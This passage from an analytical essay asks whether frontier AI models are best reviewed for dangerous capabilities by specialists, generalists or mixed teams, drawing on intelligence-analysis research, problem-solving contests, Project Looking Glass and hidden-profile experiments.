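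Their work also shows that specialists can overlook parts of their own field. Existing cyber tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected other phases, such as studying a target and avoiding detection, where AI showed significant potential. The test writers knew security well, but they had focused on the part that was easiest to set as a challenge or most interesting to them. Biologists have misjudged bottlenecks too. The planners of Hong and colleagues' trial expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on skills traditionally learned from a mentor, but 55% of the novices who had only the internet managed it. Other steps were harder than expected. The planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core sequence, nearly three times the share that did.

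The most serious reply is that an ability from another field can remove the bottleneck. Return to the three steps and suppose that the hard one is breaking through a company's software defences. The model is no better at this than before, so the security expert's estimate stays at 0.01. But the model is also persuasive, and one time in five it can talk an employee into letting the attacker in. The attacker now gets past this step with a chance of

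1 − (0.99 × 0.8) = 0.208

and the whole plot succeeds 5.2% of the time instead of 0.25%. The expert has measured the software step correctly and understated the risk by a factor of 21.

Security experts would object, with some justification, that they have known about this trick for decades. Phishing, in which an attacker deceives someone into giving access, is one of the seven kinds of attack in the Google DeepMind framework. Fields learn about routes around their bottlenecks once attackers have used those routes often enough. The problem is routes that nobody has used yet, and AI could open several. Rodriguez and Popa's team expect AI to change the resources each phase of an attack requires, and they expect attackers to adapt, so the bottleneck may be different next year.

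In a milder example from biology, Cai (2025) reported in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that general AI models are making it easier to use specialist tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model's skill with software can thus lower a barrier that biologists might have considered part of their own field. Cai works on biology evaluations at SecureBio, so in this case specialists did look beyond their field, but others may not. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a 2024 systematic review, reports that life scientists are not fully aware of the cyber threats to their work and notes the misconception that the IT department can deal with them.

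A wider test would partly answer this objection, because a security expert who let the model contact employees would have found the 5.2%. But someone has to suspect that persuasion matters before allowing it in the test, and specialists are less likely to suspect that an ability matters the further it is from their own field.

### Chemistry inside biology

Some specialists would go further and divide the existing categories. Anthropic and OpenAI each group biological and chemical weapons together, and the European code adds radiological and nuclear ones. This grouping may weaken the testing for chemical weapons. If most of the joint tests' designers are biologists, they will naturally ask whether an agent can spread, because pathogens multiply after release. Chemicals don't, so the amount made and released limits the harm, and questions about quantity matter much more.

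A test that works well for pathogens may work badly for chemicals. Biologists can organise many of their questions around particular organisms, but the danger of a chemical depends on its quantity, its form and how people are exposed to it, as well as on what it is. A model that can recite facts about 500 notorious substances might therefore be less worrying than one that can solve practical problems with a substance that isn't on any list. A biologist could easily write a test that measures only knowledge of notorious substances and think that it covered chemistry.

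A pandemic could kill people around the world, and it is hard to see how a chemical attack could do comparable damage. Defenders of the joint category usually argue from this that biology deserves priority. That is a good reason to spend less on chemistry, but hardly a reason to have biologists review the chemistry. The overlap between the two fields is a better reason to keep them together. Toxins belong to both, and much of the laboratory work is similar, so separate teams could each leave the overlap to the other. More categories also mean more boundaries to watch, since four categories make six pairs and five make 10.

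A developer can rate biological and chemical weapons separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does this and rates the model "Limited" for both, meaning that it doesn't materially change the threat compared with similar downloadable models. A developer could also keep shared methods and staff for the two fields but have chemists write the chemistry tests, which would answer most of the complaint without creating a new gap.

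However, the complaint is uncomfortable for supporters of specialist review, because it implies that experts in one field overlook important things in a neighboring field, even when the two share techniques and laboratories. If biologists can't be relied on to notice what matters in chemistry, they will probably do worse with finance or propaganda.

### Results that others can check

Clear domains also make it easier to check a result and to know who is responsible for it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and produced a standard for how developers report their tests. They began with chemical and biological benchmarks, partly because there seems to be more agreement on dangerous levels of ability there than in many other fields. Among other things, a report should state:

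- which threat the test concerns, and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out
- how many questions there were and how graders scored them
- which version of the model took the test, and with which safeguards switched on
- how well people did on the same test
- whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results mean

Such details prevent mistakes. Reflection states that it used only the text questions from a revised virology test, so a reader can tell that Beam's 52% is not directly comparable with o3's 43.8%. McCaslin and colleagues observe that many developers' reports omit such basic information, and that the people who run the tests often work under intense time pressure.

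Thresholds also benefit from clear boundaries. When a single-domain test fails, everyone knows which team to ask. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough that experts can agree on whether a model has crossed it. Arguments about the definition should happen while the test is being designed, not when a company is waiting to release a model. Joint conditions make this harder, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed. A threshold that combined biology with persuasion would need two groups of experts to agree on two measurements and on how to weigh them.

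But that clarity extends only to harms that fit a category. If a rumour brought down a bank, the manipulation team could truthfully say it had tested manipulation, and nobody would be responsible for the rumour's effect on the bank. McCaslin and colleagues say their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests themselves. A developer could follow it fully in every domain without testing any two abilities together.

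Cai says SecureBio builds one evaluation for each specific capability, then combines these into a set that covers a particular kind of attack. If the threat changes, the evaluators should still have the individual evaluations they need. This is sensible, but someone has to notice that the threat has changed and choose which evaluations to combine.

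## The case for generalist reviewers

Those who favour generalists doubt that a specialist will notice when a threat has come to involve another field. Rob Johnston, an anthropologist who was then a research fellow at the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, gave a reason for this doubt that is unrelated to AI. In *Integrating Methodologists into Teams of Substantive Experts* (2003), he argued that the training that makes someone an expert also makes them worse at questions that cross fields, and he called this the paradox of expertise.

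### How expertise narrows attention

According to Johnston, people become experts by seeing very many cases. A novice learns the rules from a mentor, begins to see patterns within a case, and later sees patterns across cases. In the last stage, the learner makes and tests new predictions instead of matching old patterns. Chess masters spend 10,000 to 20,000 hours on the game and remember about 50,000 patterns. A trainee radiologist sees about 40 cases a day, or 48,000 over a four-year residency.

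Nearly all of the cases an expert learns from come from one field. A chess master who has never played poker is a novice at poker. Years of cases also teach an expert which details to ignore, and these may include details that matter only to someone else. Johnston describes two resulting errors. In pattern bias, experts look for evidence that confirms what they expect and use earlier cases to fill gaps in the data. In heuristic bias, they apply rules of thumb that don't suit the problem.

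Johnston's main evidence is more than 200 experiments on prediction. Given the same information, experts did no better than simple statistical tables. They did better only when they knew something decisive that the tables left out. For example, a table might predict that a judge who has gone to the theatre every Friday for ten years will go this Friday, but an expert might know that the judge broke a leg on Thursday.

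This is weaker support for generalists than it seems. The experiments compared experts with formulas, so they don't show that people with broader and shallower knowledge would have predicted better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasters is closer to that question. Johnston blames narrowness, but also reports that some researchers blame inconsistency, since experts may judge the same data differently from one month to the next, which a generalist could easily do too.

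*Inflexibility of experts* (2008) tested more directly whether expertise narrows thinking. Chess players tried to solve problems that had a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and their performance fell to about that of players three standard deviations below them in skill. However, the more expert the players were, the less this happened. Great expertise seems to partly offset the narrowness that expertise causes, at least within chess. But the experiment did not test whether players could recognize that a problem in one domain was also a problem in another.

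### The economist and the chemist

Johnston's central example does require that. An economist at an intelligence agency receives data showing that a country is investing in technological infrastructure, chemical supplies, and research and development. The economist can respond in four ways:

- fit the data into a spending pattern that is already familiar
- remember them as a new pattern that may be useful later
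- dismiss them as an outlier
- consult experts in other fields

With any of the first three responses, only the economist sees the data. A chemist might be able to tell from the equipment and supplies which substance the country is making, and that it could have a military use. So only the fourth response can reveal the danger. But to choose it, the economist must already suspect that spending figures would interest a chemist. The other three responses may all be good economics, so being more careful within the field wouldn't help.

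The number of decisions makes this harder. Johnston imagines an economist who handles 100 data sets a day, any of which might matter to several other fields. With ten such fields, the economist would face 1,000 decisions a day about whom to tell. At one minute each, these would take nearly 17 hours.

A chemist who saw the data first would recognise the ingredients but wouldn't know whether spending on them had risen, or whether the country had been making the substance harmlessly for years. If both experts reported what they saw, someone further up the organisation would have to connect the reports. That person also has a background in some field, so Johnston concludes that this only passes the problem to someone else.

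A tester of AI models could be in the economist's position. Suppose a persuasion expert asks a model for rumours about banks and notices that it keeps choosing banks with large uninsured deposits. The expert could treat this as realistic detail, record it as a habit of the model, ignore it or call a bank supervisor. Someone who had never heard of the limits on deposit insurance would have little reason to call one. A generalist would need to know enough to see that a supervisor should look at the results, but not how to assess a bank.

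A calculation with invented figures shows when such modest knowledge is worth having. Suppose that noticing a combination means recognising one important fact from each of two fields, and that recognising one doesn't affect the chance of recognising the other. A specialist recognises 95% of the important facts in one field and 5% in the other, while a generalist recognises half in each. Their chances of noticing the combination are:

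specialist: 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%

generalist: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%

Two specialists working separately, one from each field, would together have about a 9% chance of finding a danger that spans both fields. If the danger lies entirely within one field, that field's specialist would have a 95% chance of finding it, compared with 50% for the generalist.

The generalist's advantage depends heavily on the 5% figure. If each specialist recognised about 14% of the important facts in the other's field, the two working separately would do as well as the generalist. Security experts, who have dealt with phishing for decades, probably know that much about persuasion. A virologist is much less likely to know that much about banking.

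### Johnston's remedy

Johnston proposed adding methodologists, who specialise in how a field reaches its conclusions, rather than replacing experts with generalists. He compared them to epidemiologists, who may advise on a study of alcoholism one day and a drug trial the next. Epidemiologists comment on the design and analysis and leave the subject matter to others. Intelligence analysts had more than 200 analytic methods available, mostly from other fields, but the agencies left individual analysts to choose among them. Methodologists would advise teams of analysts on that choice and develop new methods. Johnston also wanted formal teams organised by theme, and technology designed with the help of subject experts.

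A methodologist is a generalist only in that they work on many subjects. In AI testing, a methodologist could require each team to list the other fields an odd result might be relevant to, and then check that someone had consulted experts in those fields. This would help with the economist's problem without requiring anyone to know a little about everything. Johnston argues for the remedy but reports no trial of it.

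Johnston's later work supports movement between organisations more clearly than it supports generalists. His 2005 book, the CIA's *Analytic Culture in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, recommends that analysts move much more often across the "stovepipes" that separate agencies, so that they learn how others work. But in a 2025 Statecraft interview, *How to Be a Good Intelligence Analyst*, he criticised the CIA's practice of moving analysts to a new country or topic every two or three years to make them better generalists. He said this was "great for the career, but not so great for the account", meaning the country or topic they covered. He preferred the State Department's intelligence bureau, where analysts may spend a whole career on one account.

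Johnston also said that newcomers prepare by reading everything the agency has written about their account, which teaches them to think about it as their predecessors did. A generalist who prepared for a review by reading a developer's earlier risk reports could pick up the developer's blind spots in the same way. Even so, Johnston believes that people who concentrate on one topic are less likely to expect another topic to affect it. He would pair experts with novices, who will try anything because nobody has told them they can't.

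### Outsiders who solve problems

Scientific contests offer evidence that outsiders sometimes succeed where insiders have failed. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 research problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offered prizes for solutions. The firms' own scientists had already tried to solve most of the problems, in some cases for years. Anyone could enter. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and declared 49 of the problems solved.

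Some of the winners came from surprising fields. One laboratory couldn't work out whether an abnormality seen in its research was a sign of toxicity, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the firm. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in crystallography. In another contest, four people each found a different way to make a food-grade polymer delivery system. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin.

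Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions to see whether such cases were typical. They analysed 320 complete responses, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each extra point increased the odds of winning by 3.3%, after allowing for time spent and other factors. The standard error was about half as large as the effect, so chance could plausibly explain it. When they left out people who had worked in teams, the underlying estimate was no longer statistically significant.

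The average distance was only 2.9, so most solvers were working fairly close to their own fields. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that at greater distances the advantage would shrink and then reverse. Their study couldn't show this, because people chose their own problems, and those who felt too far from a problem probably never entered.

The results don't favour generalists either. In the full analysis, solvers who listed fewer scientific interests were slightly more likely to win. The contests seem to have rewarded specialists from other fields, such as the crystallographer, who knew one set of methods well and saw a new use for it. A generalist with only a working knowledge of crystallography might have suggested using it but probably couldn't have applied it.

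Shi and Evans (2019) found similar evidence in a much larger study, *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, which analysed tens of millions of papers and patents. They measured the variety of fields in each scientist's career, the variety within each team, and the distance between a team's background and the field in which it published. These correspond roughly to a generalist, a mixed team and a visiting specialist. In biomedicine, all three were associated with more citations, but distance was the best predictor. Papers by teams publishing furthest from their background were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited. For patents, distance made no significant difference.

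These figures cover only published papers, so they leave out outsiders whose work no journal accepted. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found what seems to be the opposite, a "pivot penalty" in which the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. This is a guess, but outsiders may do well when they bring their own methods to someone else's problem and badly when they start again in a new field. If so, a developer might gain more by showing a puzzling result to experts from unexpected fields than by hiring someone who knows a little about each field.

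Contest entries were also much easier to check than suspected AI risks. The firms received about ten submissions per problem, or roughly 1,600 in all, and gave prizes to 75. They could reject the other 95% because they had written down in advance what a solution must do, and their scientists could judge whether an entry did it. Nobody can start a real bank run to see whether the generalist was right, and the absence of a run so far proves little. A reviewer looking for cross-domain risks also has to find the problem first. The contests didn't test that ability, because the firms knew what their problem was before they asked for help.

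### Models without a natural domain

General-purpose AI strengthens the case for generalists because it is unclear which specialists should review it. A nuclear regulator knows roughly which engineers to hire because a reactor has one main purpose, but a language model may help with both laboratory protocols and loan applications. A developer has to decide which fields matter before choosing specialists, and the lists in frontier safety frameworks largely record that decision.

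A review by specialists can't cover much beyond the list used to choose them. For example, a developer that followed one of the main frameworks would have no obvious reason to hire a bank supervisor. For the same reason, the argument that specialists can stop a plot by watching its hardest step holds only if that step belongs to a field that one of them covers.

A list of reporting headings can also affect how testers interpret what they find. A tester who must report under four headings may set aside a result that fits none of them, as an economist might set aside an outlier. A generalist with no assigned heading is freer to ask what an odd result could mean outside the test.

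But generalists can't look everywhere either. At one working day each, the 276 pairs of risk categories would take more than a year, and there are also 2,024 groups of three. A generalist has to choose which combinations to examine, and will probably choose those that recent reading or news has brought to mind. These choices amount to an unwritten list, which is harder for others to criticise than a published one. It therefore seems better to keep the published list and also give someone the time and authority to look beyond it. That person would need access to the model and the specialists' reports, since specialists may leave out details they think are unimportant.

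### Vague scenarios and unnoticed gaps

Critics of generalists object that shallow knowledge produces vague scenarios. Nobody can test a warning that AI propaganda "could interact with financial fragility." A useful warning would identify the kind of bank at risk, the share of its uninsured deposits that would have to leave, and how quickly the central bank could lend to it. A generalist may not know to ask about these details. A vague warning may also stay on a developer's agenda for years because nobody can disprove it, and the specialists who have to answer it may lose patience.

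A developer could reduce this problem by asking generalists to set out each step of a scenario and name the kind of expert who could show that it wouldn't work. Someone who had read a little about bank runs could do this without estimating the withdrawals. If the generalist couldn't name the steps, the developer could reasonably set the warning aside until someone made it more specific. The developer would sometimes set aside a real danger that the generalist had sensed but couldn't yet describe.

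Another objection, which Johnston's own paper supports, is that generalists may be unaware of gaps in their knowledge. Experts check their solutions more often than novices do, and are better at noticing their mistakes and recognising when they lack information. A generalist may lack these strengths in the fields under review.

However, experts notice missing information mainly in their own field. Johnston's economist would probably notice a missing year of spending data but not the absence of a chemist's opinion. Generalists are more likely to think of asking the chemist but less likely to notice that an answer is incomplete. A developer should therefore take a generalist's questions more seriously than the same person's estimates. If a generalist asks whether a rumour could close a particular bank and guesses a 10% chance, the developer should ask a bank supervisor and give the 10% very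 little weight.

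## The case for mixed teams, and why they often fail to pool what they know

A generalist who asks a bank supervisor about rumours is already working in a mixed team of two. People who favour such teams think the dispute between specialists and generalists puts too much weight on who the reviewers are. They think it matters more whether the members pool the facts each of them holds, so that the whole team can use them. The evidence on how well teams do this is rather discouraging, though it comes from simulated terrorist plots and laboratory exercises, not from reviews of AI systems.

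### How often pooling has to work

The calculation for single reviewers extends to pairs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a risk has two halves from different fields. A specialist recognises the half from their own field with a chance of 0.9 and the other half with a chance of 0.1. A generalist recognises each half with a chance of 0.5. Assume that all these chances are independent. Two people who work apart catch the risk only if at least one of them recognises both halves:

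two specialists apart: 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.1)² = 17%

two generalists apart: 1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)² = 44%

Two specialists who pool everything catch the risk as long as somebody recognises each half. The chance that both of them miss a given half is 0.1 × 0.9, so the result is:

two specialists who pool: (1 − 0.1 × 0.9)² = 83%

Real teams fall somewhere between pooling everything and pooling nothing. If the specialists pool fully in a share q of their reviews and work as if alone in the rest, their chance of catching the risk is about 0.17 + 0.66q. That exceeds the generalists' 44% once q passes about 40%. Below that point, a developer would do better with the two generalists, even though the specialists together know far more.

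If the generalists also pool what they know, they catch the risk 56% of the time. If both pairs pool equally often, the specialists need to pool successfully in half of their reviews to come out ahead. Adding a third field and a third person to each side changes little. Three specialists working apart find a three-part risk 3% of the time, three generalists working apart find it 33% of the time, and three specialists who pool find it 78% of the time. The specialists still need to pool successfully in about 40% of their reviews to match generalists working apart, although three people have more trouble pooling than two.

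A more doubtful assumption is that reviewers who recognise their half of a risk will mention it. In the bank case, a supervisor who finds that the model reads balance sheets well has no obvious reason to raise this at a meeting about dangers. A team that discusses only its members' worries will therefore leave out many relevant facts that seem harmless to the people who know them.

### Able members and no plan

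Woolley, Gerbasi and colleagues (2008), in *Bringing in the Experts*, tested how expertise and planning together affect analytic teams. Some teams included members with expert-level mental abilities suited to the task, and others did not. In each group, some teams also received help that encouraged them to plan their work together. Good analysis required both experts and planning. Without the planning, adding experts lowered a team's performance.

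Expertise helped the teams that planned together and held back those that didn't. Planning seems to have worked by getting teams to pool what they knew. Teams that planned together were more likely to integrate their information on the main parts of the problem, and this integration statistically accounted for the joint effect of expertise and planning.

In this experiment, however, "expert" means someone with high ability at a kind of thinking the task needed, not someone with knowledge of a field. So the experiment doesn't show that adding a virologist to an unplanned review would make the review worse. A virologist brings facts that nobody else in the room has, and a team that ignored those facts would probably be no worse off than a team with no virologist. Adding a virologist might do harm if the others wrongly assumed that the virologist had dealt with everything biological, but that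 is a guess.

A safer lesson to carry over is that recruiting the right people is only part of the job. The European code of practice calls for multi-disciplinary evaluation teams, but doesn't cover how members will use one another's skills. Hastie (2011), in *Group Processes in Intelligence Analysis*, describes another experiment from the same research group, in which some people thought mainly in pictures and others mainly in words. Teams benefited most from this difference when each person's role, navigating or collecting targets, matched their way of thinking.

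Anita Woolley, who led the 2008 study, later found signs that some groups are better at working together than others. The National Academies' *Emerging Understandings of Group-Related Characteristics* summarises her talk on this research. In one study, 40 groups each spent at least five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, choosing an answer and negotiating. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, and this general ability predicted their results in a video game far better than the members' IQ scores. Groups in which one person did most of the talking tended to do worse. Variety in members' thinking styles helped up to a point, but beyond that, members had difficulty communicating and agreeing on a strategy.

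This is good evidence that composition matters less than cooperation, but researchers dispute it. Several other laboratory studies found that members' average ability was the most consistent predictor of group performance. The tasks also limit what either side can claim, because anyone can brainstorm or play a video game. A team without a virologist could not judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, however tactfully its members took turns.

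### Project Looking Glass

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA officer Fred Ambrose created Project Looking Glass, a simulation in which one team plans a terrorist attack and another tries to discover the plan. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, the psychologist Richard Hackman describes a three-day run in which the target was a coastal city with a large naval base. The attackers, or red team, were specialists in science and technology, and the organisers gave them a day of lectures on how terrorists think. The defenders, or blue team, came from intelligence agencies, law enforcement and the military. They could watch videos of some of the red team's discussions, read some of its messages and question a third group that played the rest of the intelligence community.

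The red team first went through what its members knew and whom they could call for help, then considered how to do the most damage with those resources. The blue team went round the room, and each member named an employer and a role. When the first video showed the red team comparing areas of expertise, the blue team decided that nothing specific was happening yet and relaxed a little. Yet the video was very useful evidence. Hackman advises defenders to start from their adversaries' skills and contacts, because these rule out most imaginable plots.

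As the blue team grew frustrated, it asked for more and more data. The police and the intelligence officers began to dismiss each other's hypotheses immediately. By the end, the members agreed only that their leader should be replaced. The red team had planned a feint to draw away the emergency services, followed by a technological attack that would devastate the city. The blue team's final briefing correctly identified some aspects of this plot but missed how they fit together. Siloed reviewers might likewise hold every fact about a cross-domain risk without seeing the risk.

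In another run, a blue team was monitoring the red team's computers, and a man from law enforcement said that the red team was only exchanging dirty pictures. A woman with a doctorate in computer science thought the attackers were hiding messages inside large image files, a technique called steganography. "Honey, just let us handle this," her colleague replied. The team had a specialist who recognised the danger and said so, but it still failed to pool its knowledge. In Hackman's view, her colleagues did not take her seriously because of her discipline, employer and gender.

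Ferringer (2024), in *The Science of Teamwork in the Intelligence Community*, adds details from the researchers who watched. Two blue teams issued more than 150 requests for information during one exercise. One team tracked its requests in a spreadsheet of over 20 pages but hardly discussed what the answers meant. A member had extensive knowledge of a subject that is redacted in the report, but an observer wrote, "Nobody is asking for his input." Another observer, Rob Johnston, who had described the paradox of expertise, recalled that the exercise was meant to study the attackers but by the end was all about fixing the blue teams.

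Hackman reports that blue teams have failed again and again in these simulations, and offers four possible reasons:

- Attackers have to do one thing well, while defenders have to consider every reasonable possibility.
- Red teams found out what their members knew and used it.
- Blue teams held stereotypes about their adversaries and about one another.
- Red teams developed a way of working that suited the task, while blue teams fell back on the habits of their home organisations.

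Only the middle two reasons are directly about pooling knowledge, and the simulations can't show how much each contributed. The comparison was also uneven, because a red team could choose any plan and a blue team had to find that particular one.

Woolley tried to isolate the effect of playing offence or defence. According to CBS News' *To Manage Better, Think Like a Terrorist*, she observed eight teams that had the same information about a threat. Four tried to prevent an attack, while the other four adopted the terrorists' perspective and planned one. The defensive teams felt they had to exhaust every possibility, kept turning to outside experts and made poor use of their own members. The offensive teams settled quickly on simple plans, enjoyed themselves and had to be reminded to stop for lunch. They also saw their opponents as weak, which could lead to dangerous overconfidence.

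The two accounts differ on who took part. CBS News describes all eight teams as drawn from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies, whereas Hackman's attackers came from universities, industry and national laboratories. If the two sides had similar members, the task itself probably caused much of the difference between them. If they didn't, the attackers may have pooled their knowledge better because scientists found it easier to work with other scientists than police officers did with spies. Woolley later replicated her findings in a laboratory, which makes it more likely that the task matters. But there were only eight teams, and neither account includes a team of generalists, so the exercise can't show whether generalists would have noticed the feint.

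Reviewers of an AI model are defenders in this sense, because they have to consider everything anyone might do with it. Hackman suggests that defenders ask what they would do with the adversary's abilities and resources. A mixed team could take the list of things a model does unusually well and plan the worst use of them. This is ordinary red teaming, except that the attackers would draw on every field's results at once. It would also shorten the search. If a model showed unusual ability in only five of 24 areas, the team would have 10 pairs to consider instead of 276. However, the blue teams almost never used this approach, so Looking Glass offers little evidence that it would have worked.

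### Facts that only one member knows

Stereotypes and vague goals made things harder for the blue teams, but groups without these problems also fail to pool what they know. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with a kind of experiment called a hidden profile. The experimenter gives some facts to every member of a group and other facts to only one member each. The shared facts favour a worse choice than the full set does, and nobody can identify the better choice without hearing what the others know.

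*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person therefore has two reasons to convict and one to acquit, so all three would vote guilty without discussion, even though the group has three reasons to acquit and only two to convict.

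A safety review could have the same structure. Suppose three reviewers all know that a model refused most harmful requests and that its predecessor caused no serious incidents. Only the persuasion expert knows that the model adjusts its rumours to the audience, only the banking expert knows that it can identify weak banks, and only the security expert knows that it can run hundreds of convincing accounts. Each reviewer has two reassuring facts and one mildly worrying one, so all three may approve the release.

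Experiments usually involve more facts. In an example from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, three judges choose between two candidates:

| | What each judge knows | What all three know together |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate A** | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| **Candidate B** | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths, but each knows only some of the facts that would change their minds. If they compare only their conclusions, they will find they agree on B and may see no reason to continue. To discover that A is better, they have to exchange those facts, and people rarely do this well enough.

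Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were scattered than when every member had all of them. If "eight times less likely" compares probabilities, groups with scattered facts succeed at most 12.5% of the time. If it compares odds, and groups with all the facts succeed, say, 80% of the time, groups with scattered facts succeed about 33% of the time. Both figures are below the 40% that the two specialists needed, although that threshold came from invented numbers and would change with them.

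Simple chance can account for part of the failure. Suppose that each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. The group will hear a fact that all three know 78% of the time:

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

The group has a 40% chance of hearing a fact that only one member knows, and only a 6% chance (0.4³) of hearing all three exonerating facts in the suspect's case. With six members, the chance of hearing a fact that everyone knows rises to 95%, but the chance of hearing a fact that only one member knows stays at 40%. This fits other research finding that larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on shared information, without necessarily bringing out more of what individuals know.

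Better motives don't solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave all members of a group the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but most groups still chose the worse option. More discussion may not solve it either, because people give less weight to facts that contradict their initial preference. Experiments that separated this effect from the discussion suggest that almost half of groups would fail even if the members exchanged every relevant fact. A reviewer who has already decided that a model is safe may hear about the weak banks and consider them a minor detail.

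Hidden-profile experiments probably make teams look worse than they usually are, because the researchers arrange the facts so that first impressions mislead. Nobody knows how many AI reviews have this structure. If the shared facts about a model already suggest danger, a team can reach the right answer with little pooling. But cross-domain risks are likely to resemble hidden profiles more than most risks do, since each field's results can look acceptable alone. Participants also had the advantage of knowing that they had to choose between two candidates or decide on a verdict, while a safety team isn't given a list of possible risks, such as a bank run, to choose from.

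### Getting the facts onto the table

Mixed teams have one advantage over the groups in a typical hidden-profile experiment, where no member is the recognised expert on any set of facts. Everyone on a safety team knows to ask the virologist about viruses. Hastie cites several experiments in which groups worked better when members knew one another's specialities. Psychologists call this knowledge of who knows what "transactive memory". Teams can build it by training together, or a manager can tell the members what each of them knows. Almost all the red teams in Looking Glass compared credentials early on, and while planning they also found uses for what members knew from their hobbies.

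Knowing who the virologist is helps only if someone thinks of a question about viruses. It is safer to have more than one person learn each important fact. In online groups of 30, people mentioned a rare fact less often than a common one if only one member knew it, but just as often if a third of the members did. A developer could ask each specialist to read another field's full results before the team meets and list anything that might matter to their own field. A generalist who had read all the reports would do this for every field. Generalists are useful on such a team because they share some knowledge with each specialist, and their shallow knowledge matters less because a specialist can correct it.

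A group can also assign someone to argue against its favourite option. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make it harder to act on the decision. The benefit may shrink when the profile is more deeply hidden. Genuine disagreement may also help. Hastie reports that most problem-solving groups do better when members start with different opinions about the right answer.

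*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) combines much of this research in a model with two quantities, intensity and bias. A group has to get both right when it discusses information and when its members think about what they have heard. The model helps explain why a longer meeting may achieve little. The extra time adds intensity, but the bias remains if the discussion keeps returning to what everyone already knows.

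Discussion can also start too early. The World Economic Forum's *Why working in big groups won't help you solve big problems* (2015) describes an experiment led by Jesse Shore of Boston University, in which groups of 16 played an online game about an impending terrorist attack. Working together helped people gather information, but they solved the problem better in pairs or very small groups. For estimates, Hastie similarly recommends that members search independently at first, then pool what they have found, and try to agree only at the end. In an AI review, specialists would write down their results and suspicions before hearing anyone else's, and several pairs would then try to build a dangerous combination from the full set.

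Technical aids for teamwork have a less encouraging record. Carnegie Mellon University's *Real-Time Feedback on Metrics of Collaborative Processes Failed to Boost Performance* describes a study that gave teams live measurements of how they were collaborating. The feedback did not reliably improve their work and may sometimes have made it worse. This seems consistent with Hackman's rough estimate that 60% of the variation in how well teams do depends on the conditions in which they work, such as a clear purpose and the right members, 30% on how well the team starts, and only 10% on coaching during the work. If he is right, a developer whose biology and cyber teams have separate goals and deadlines will gain little by sending a facilitator to their joint meeting.

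### Time, secrecy and the pressure to agree

American intelligence agencies face a version of the developers' problem. In *Collaboration* (2011), a National Research Council committee advising those agencies gives the example of analysts who want to know whether a gathering of 20 people in a Yemeni village involves terrorists. The answer might depend on local culture, how terrorists recruit and whether money has been flowing into the village. Experts in each subject could guess at what the others know, but people tend to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge, partly because missing information is harder to notice than information they have. The committee concluded that the experts would do better to consult one another.

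The committee expects teams to perform best at an intermediate level of collaboration. Working together more brings more benefits at first, but the drawbacks also grow. Team members spend time on coordination and on understanding each other's perspectives, and they can become so overloaded with information that they miss the few facts that matter. The committee thinks overload contributed to the failures to foresee the attacks on Pearl Harbor and on 11 September. A varied team is therefore worth the trouble for complex problems but may be a waste for simple ones. For example, a developer that wants to know whether a model can recite facts about toxins needs only a chemist.

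Larger teams are harder to coordinate. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to understand each other, and 10 people form 45. Hastie suggests about five members for a typical analysis team and observes that teams are usually too large and not diverse enough. But five specialists can't cover 24 categories of risk. A developer could keep a small permanent team and bring in others when the results require it, but then the permanent members must recognise when to call someone, which Johnston's economist found difficult. Testers are also short of time and could easily skip exchanging full results between fields.

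Secrecy is a harder problem, because there are often good reasons for it. The National Research Council points out that need-to-know rules also limit people's awareness of what others know. An analyst can't ask for a report without knowing that it exists. AI developers have comparable rules. Detailed results from testing a model's biological weapons abilities could help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence about automated research to protect its commercial position. If a biologist isn't allowed to tell the cyber team what a model can do in biology, neither team can work out what the model's biological and cyber abilities would do together.

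Part of the solution may be for teams to share what a model can do without sharing the methods involved. If a model can guide novices through a laboratory procedure, the cyber team can consider how it might be misused without knowing the steps. The committee also proposes that agencies publicise each analyst's speciality, so that others know whom to approach without first seeing secret material. It expects sharper specialisation to improve collaboration, because people with clearly separate subjects are less likely to feel that a colleague is intruding. It also noticed that agencies gave credit mainly for direct contributions to a report and had no explicit way to reward help with someone else's. AI companies may likewise fail to reward a biologist who spends a week on the manipulation team's puzzle.

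The committee acknowledged that little of this had been tested on intelligence teams. The agencies were enthusiastic about A-Space, an online system for sharing information between analysts, but no one had rigorously evaluated which tools of this kind worked. The committee asked for experiments, for example on when a manager should give the same problem to two independent teams and compare their answers.

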